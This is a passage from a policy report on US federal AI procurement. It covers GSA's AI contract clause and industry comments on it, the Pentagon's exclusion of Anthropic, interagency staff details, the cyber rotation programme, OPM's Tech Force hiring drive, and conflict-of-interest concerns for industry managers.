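GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Many were about who should be responsible when one company develops a model and another sells it. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir were worried about the treatment of open and third-party models.

Nvidia objected that the publisher of an open model might have to meet duties to protect government data that it never receives. Since such a publisher may have no relationship with the government, contractors might have had to stop using its model. GSA largely accepted this point, and contractors now have to pass duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

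GSA was less generous about foreign control. Contractors don't have to pass those requirements down for fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. Open-weight models, whose developers publish only the weights, get no such exception. Most of the best-known "open" models are open-weight, so the exception probably helps few products that agencies would want. GSA may have wanted to keep out Chinese models, many of which are open-weight.

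Palantir, whose software gives customers access to other companies' models, had the opposite complaint to Nvidia's. It thought it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it cannot control, and asked GSA to withdraw the proposal. It also argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule. GSA went ahead, leaving the main contractor responsible for carrying out the clause and requiring it to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. This is hard on platforms, but agencies would be worse off if neither the seller nor the developer were responsible, because they would have nobody to hold to the contract when a model failed.

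In its comments on the March draft, the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) had also warned that burdensome requirements can drive companies out of the government market. The limits on scope and the 25% cap should reduce this risk, especially for smaller firms. On a $2 million order, for example, a contractor would owe at most $500,000 for removing the system.

### How much influence purchasing gives

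The government's spending has given it little direct leverage over the largest developers. If an agency pays $1 for a year of ChatGPT, cancelling the contract costs OpenAI $1, and 25% of the order is 25 cents. The threat to cancel still has some force because the developer would also lose users and possible later sales. Token pricing will give agencies more money to withhold, but their threat to cancel will be weaker if they depend on the product.

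Exclusion can do far more damage. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that restoring the full ban would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so most of the threatened loss came from other customers, who might leave to protect their own government work or to avoid being associated with the company. The government did not rebut Anthropic's estimates, but it pointed out that the company's valuation had risen. Lin attributed that rise to her injunction.

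However, the most damaging part of the ban, which barred contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, was also the hardest to defend in court. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. The government can still exclude a company from defence work, at least while the September appeals ruling stands, but that is a much smaller threat.

The threat also did not make Anthropic give up its two restrictions. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. But Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised its concerns, so they might have accepted without the threat. The government also still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April 2026 the company began giving selected partners a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity.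 News reports cited in the California case said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using it. Exclusion works best on companies whose products are easy to replace, and the most advanced developers are the least likely to have such products.

These conditions deal with the quality, neutrality, security and permitted use of a product. None directly concerns catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The system cards that agencies collect under M-26-04 may include tests for dangerous capabilities, but a developer doesn't have to run such tests or meet any standard in them. Contractors must report weaker safety guardrails, but GSA set no minimum level for them. In the Anthropic dispute, which involved potentially lethal uses, the developer wanted the restrictions and the government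 used its purchasing power to try to remove them. The conditions also apply only to what the government buys, so they don't cover a more powerful model that a developer keeps for its own use.

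## The staff exchange and the hiring programme that followed, 2025 to 2026

Many of the contract conditions from OMB and GSA work only if the agency has someone who can test a model or notice a breach. The Action Plan proposed that agencies without such people borrow them from other agencies. The main programme that followed was Tech Force, an OPM hiring drive that brings new people into the government rather than moving existing experts between agencies.

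### How one agency lends an employee to another

Lending staff within a department is fairly simple. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* allows the head of a department to move an employee between its offices by written order for up to 120 days, and to renew the order.

Agencies usually lend each other staff under the Economy Act of 1932, which lets one agency order services from another. OpenJurist's *31 USC 1535* reproduces the conditions. The borrowing agency must have the money, decide that the order is in the government's best interest, and decide that a company could not do the work as conveniently or cheaply. The lending agency must be able to provide the service, and the borrower pays for it.

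The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explained in *Questions Concerning the Detailing of HHS Employees* (1985) why lending staff to another agency for free is generally unlawful. Congress gives each agency money for particular purposes. If the Energy Department pays a data scientist to work on a Labor Department programme, it spends money on something Congress did not fund it to do, and Labor ends up with more than Congress gave it. GAO made exceptions for staff loans that cost very little and for work that also serves the lender's own purposes. The second exception might cover two agencies building the same fraud-detection tool. Congress can also authorise free staff loans by law.

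The employee keeps the same pay and benefits during the detail. At HHS, a detail to another agency can last up to 180 days, with extensions, according to the department's *Details and Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Assignments* (2024). Either side can end it early. Lending is discretionary at HHS and depends on whether the office can spare the person without harming its work or having to hire someone else.

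Reimbursement only partly helps an agency that lends a specialist. If someone earning $160,000 a year goes on a six-month detail, the lender gets about $80,000 back. But ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI. A replacement would arrive more than halfway through the detail, and when the specialist returned soon afterwards, the office would have two people for one job.

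Details also take an average of two and a half to three months to process, according to GSA's *External Details*, a handbook page for its technology staff. The Action Plan's "rapid details" would therefore probably need a standing agreement that settled payment and paperwork in advance.

### The cyber rotation programme

The closest precedent is the Federal Rotational Cyber Workforce Program, which Congress created in June 2022 for IT and cybersecurity staff. Rotations last from six months to a year. Participants must then work for their home agency for at least as long as they were away, so it gets some benefit from what they learned. But OPM's *Federal Rotational Cyber Workforce Program* describes the rotations as non-reimbursable, so the home agency keeps paying participants while they are away.

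GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) found that agencies advertised at least 75 rotation positions in 2023, at least 31 in 2024, and none in 2025 or 2026. Employees submitted 634 applications, but only eight people went on a rotation, leaving more than nine in ten of the advertised positions empty.

OPM gave GAO several reasons. Many applicants had not first got permission from their home agency, and some were contractors, who were not eligible. Others were underqualified. The programme was supposed to develop people's skills, but almost all of the positions were at grade GS-12 or above, in the upper half of the main federal pay scale, and many required significant experience. Managers and personnel staff often didn't know the programme existed, and found it easier to arrange rotations inside their own agency.

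In October 2024 OPM recommended that it give home agencies incentives to lend staff, encourage lower-graded positions and write common guidance. OPM told GAO that it had not acted on them because it was reassessing its resources and priorities. It has also stopped advertising positions, and the law expires in June 2027.

An AI exchange might avoid some of these problems. The Action Plan proposed sending specialists where agencies needed them, so borrowing agencies could ask for experienced people without defeating the purpose. But this would make lending harder on the home agency, which would lose an expert instead of a trainee. The cyber programme suggests that a law, a website and plenty of volunteers are not enough if managers have no reason to lend their staff.

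### What happened to the AI exchange

Web searches on OPM and the Chief AI Officer Council found no public record that the AI staff exchange had launched by December 2026. The searches did not cover agencies' own AI strategies, which might describe one, and agencies can lend each other AI staff without announcing it.

One likely reason for the lack of visible progress is that nobody clearly owned the task, although the trade publication MeriTalk read the plan as giving it to OMB, with the council as the hub. On 17 December 2025, OPM reminded agencies of ways to recruit and keep technical staff. The memo, Hinton (2025), *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*, covers pay and faster hiring but does not mention an exchange. By then OPM was focused on Tech Force, which it had announced two days earlier.

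### Tech Force

OPM presented Tech Force as a "critical aspect" of carrying out the president's AI plans. The agency wanted about 1,000 people in the first group, mostly early in their careers, to work on AI, software and data for two years. According to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*, most would earn between $130,000 and $195,000.

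OPM recruits and assesses the candidates, and agencies choose from a shared list. The agencies hire the people they choose under Schedule A, a special authority that avoids the rating and ranking of applicants used in ordinary hiring. The agencies also pay for these hires, and at the advertised salaries, 1,000 people would cost $130 million to $195 million a year before benefits.

About 30 companies signed up as initial partners, including Google Public Sector, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. They can offer training, nominate their own employees for temporary government jobs, and consider hiring Tech Force members afterwards. OPM later added others, including Scale AI and Cognition AI.

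Hiring took much longer than OPM had hoped. Its director, Scott Kupor, originally wanted 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that agencies had hired roughly 200 people by May, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November. Kupor said the programme was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach its goal.

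Growing from 60 to 500 in five months is respectable, and faster than the spring figures suggested. But a shared list of candidates doesn't fix the steps that each agency still controls. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained that personnel offices might take a month to bring people on board. Pete Waterman, the director of FedRAMP, wrote in a post that the preference for veterans in federal hiring had made it difficult to hire for the programme. The post led to Waterman's temporary administrative leave. Earlier shared hiring efforts also slowed after recruitment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* describes agencies that asked for candidates and then hired slowly, or found that their needs had changed.

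OPM has kept expanding the idea. It launched NASA Force with NASA in March 2026, and the Pentagon started its own "War Force" in June, as Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*.

### Earlier programmes and the losses of 2025

The Biden administration had run a similar drive, the AI Talent Surge, after an executive order in October 2023. It brought in more than 250 AI practitioners in about a year, according to OPM (2024). Tech Force reached twice that number in eleven months, but its total includes various kinds of engineers, so the gap in the number of AI specialists may be smaller.

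The US Digital Corps, which began in 2021, recruits early-career technologists. Its 2024 group had only 70 fellows. The programme is still running, and Robles (2026) reported on its July graduation in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*.

The Digital Corps is especially relevant to the exchange because GSA hired the fellows to detail them to other agencies, so no office had to give up someone it relied on. A central pool of AI specialists could work the same way. With Tech Force, OPM chose to have agencies employ people directly, which gives agencies full-time staff but makes it harder to move specialists to an agency that needs them more.

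These programmes are small next to the staff losses of 2025. More than 300,000 employees left the government that year, about 600 for every Tech Force engineer at work by November 2026. Most were presumably not technologists, so the total doesn't measure the loss of technical skill. But GSA also closed 18F, its in-house digital team, in March 2025. Such cuts make an exchange more useful to agencies that have lost their experts, but leave fewer agencies with experts to lend.

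Kupor told the Digital Corps graduates that "this government has starved for talent", a little awkward coming from an administration that had spent a year shrinking the workforce. Newhouse (2026) noted in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that the Biden administration had used many of the same recruiting methods. Kupor has said that Tech Force is also meant to bring in younger people, who make up a very small share of federal staff. In August OPM set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early in their careers, Newhouse (2026) reported in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*.

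### Criticisms of Tech Force

LawAI supported the programme but expected problems with its speed, funding and lasting value. Security clearances typically take two to six months or more, so LawAI suggested interim clearances, which let people start before the final decision. Kupor answered that agencies had promised to process clearances as efficiently as they could.

LawAI also worried that agencies without spare money would hire late or not at all, and that small agencies would lose candidates to famous ones. It proposed that Congress fund the programme directly and that OPM match candidates to agencies, as a central system matches new doctors to hospitals. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) also asked Congress to fund Tech Force and proposed a part-time reserve. Matching seems especially valuable for the agencies the Action Plan was meant to help, since they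 are probably the least able to compete for staff.

Another problem with the two-year term is that people may leave just as they have learned how their agency works. LawAI recommended an executive order that would give former members up to three years after they finish to take permanent federal jobs without competing against the public. A House bill from November 2026 would also create a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

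### Conflicts of interest

Partner companies can nominate experienced managers to lead Tech Force teams. These managers become federal employees and must resign from their companies or take unpaid leave. But OPM expects that they will usually be able to keep deferred pay, such as shares they receive over several years.

If a manager on leave from OpenAI still held its shares and joined an agency that was choosing between ChatGPT and Claude, the manager would probably have to stay out of the decision. Conflict of interest rules bar federal employees from official actions that could unduly benefit them financially. This protects the purchase, but the agency loses the manager's help when it may need it most. Other conflicts are less obvious. A manager could design a system that works best with a former employer's products long before anyone starts a purchase, and younger staff may hope for a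 job at a partner company.

OPM leaves companies to review deferred pay case by case, and LawAI thinks agency ethics offices may also have to review individual conflicts. LawAI's main concern was that this uncertainty would deter good candidates. The risk to purchasing deserves at least as much attention, though few people are involved so far. In June 2026, the first of the industry managers had only recently started work at OPM.

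The Pentagon has gone further to attract people from industry. Participants in its separate exchange with companies no longer automatically face the usual legal restrictions on former government employees when they return to their companies. The department's fact sheet, DoW (2026), argues that these restrictions had discouraged people from taking part. That is probably true, but the restrictions, which include cooling-off periods, also made it harder for participants to use their government contacts to benefit their employers.

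### Tours in industry

In June 2026 OPM proposed sending civil servants to work temporarily at companies. Kevin Hennecken, who leads Tech Force, said this would expose them to different ways of working, and named NASA as a possible place to start. NASA staff already visit companies for a week or two, which Hennecken thought was too short. FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry* describes an idea under discussion and gives no launch date or number of places.

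LawAI had recommended something similar, because returning employees could teach their colleagues. An official who had seen how an AI company sets its prices would negotiate better. But the home agency would lose that person's work while they were away, as it does with an ordinary detail, and other agencies would gain nothing until the employee came back.

### Why purchasing depends on these staff

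The benefits office that wants software to summarise case files needs someone to run a sample of old files through several models and check whether the summaries leave out facts that would change a decision. Without that person, the office has to rely on the vendor's test scores or on GSA's general tests on USAi. Someone also has to repeat the test when the vendor updates the model, since the office can't count on a warning under GSA's clause.

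Contracting staff matter just as much. They have to estimate token use, negotiate a spending limit, and make sure that the agency can move its data and prompts to another supplier. When an agency claims that only one product meets its needs, as HHS did with Claude, a technical colleague can tell the contracting staff whether that is true.

Tech Force could supply some of the testers, but LawAI noted that the programme's listed projects focus on building and modernising systems and do not explicitly include evaluating AI. The programme recruits engineers, data and security specialists, and technical project managers, so it does little about the shortage of contracting officers who understand AI. Such officers are also hard to hire from outside, because federal procurement rules take years to learn. An officer who has already negotiated one AI contract could help another agency within weeks,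 so a detail is a good way to share that experience.
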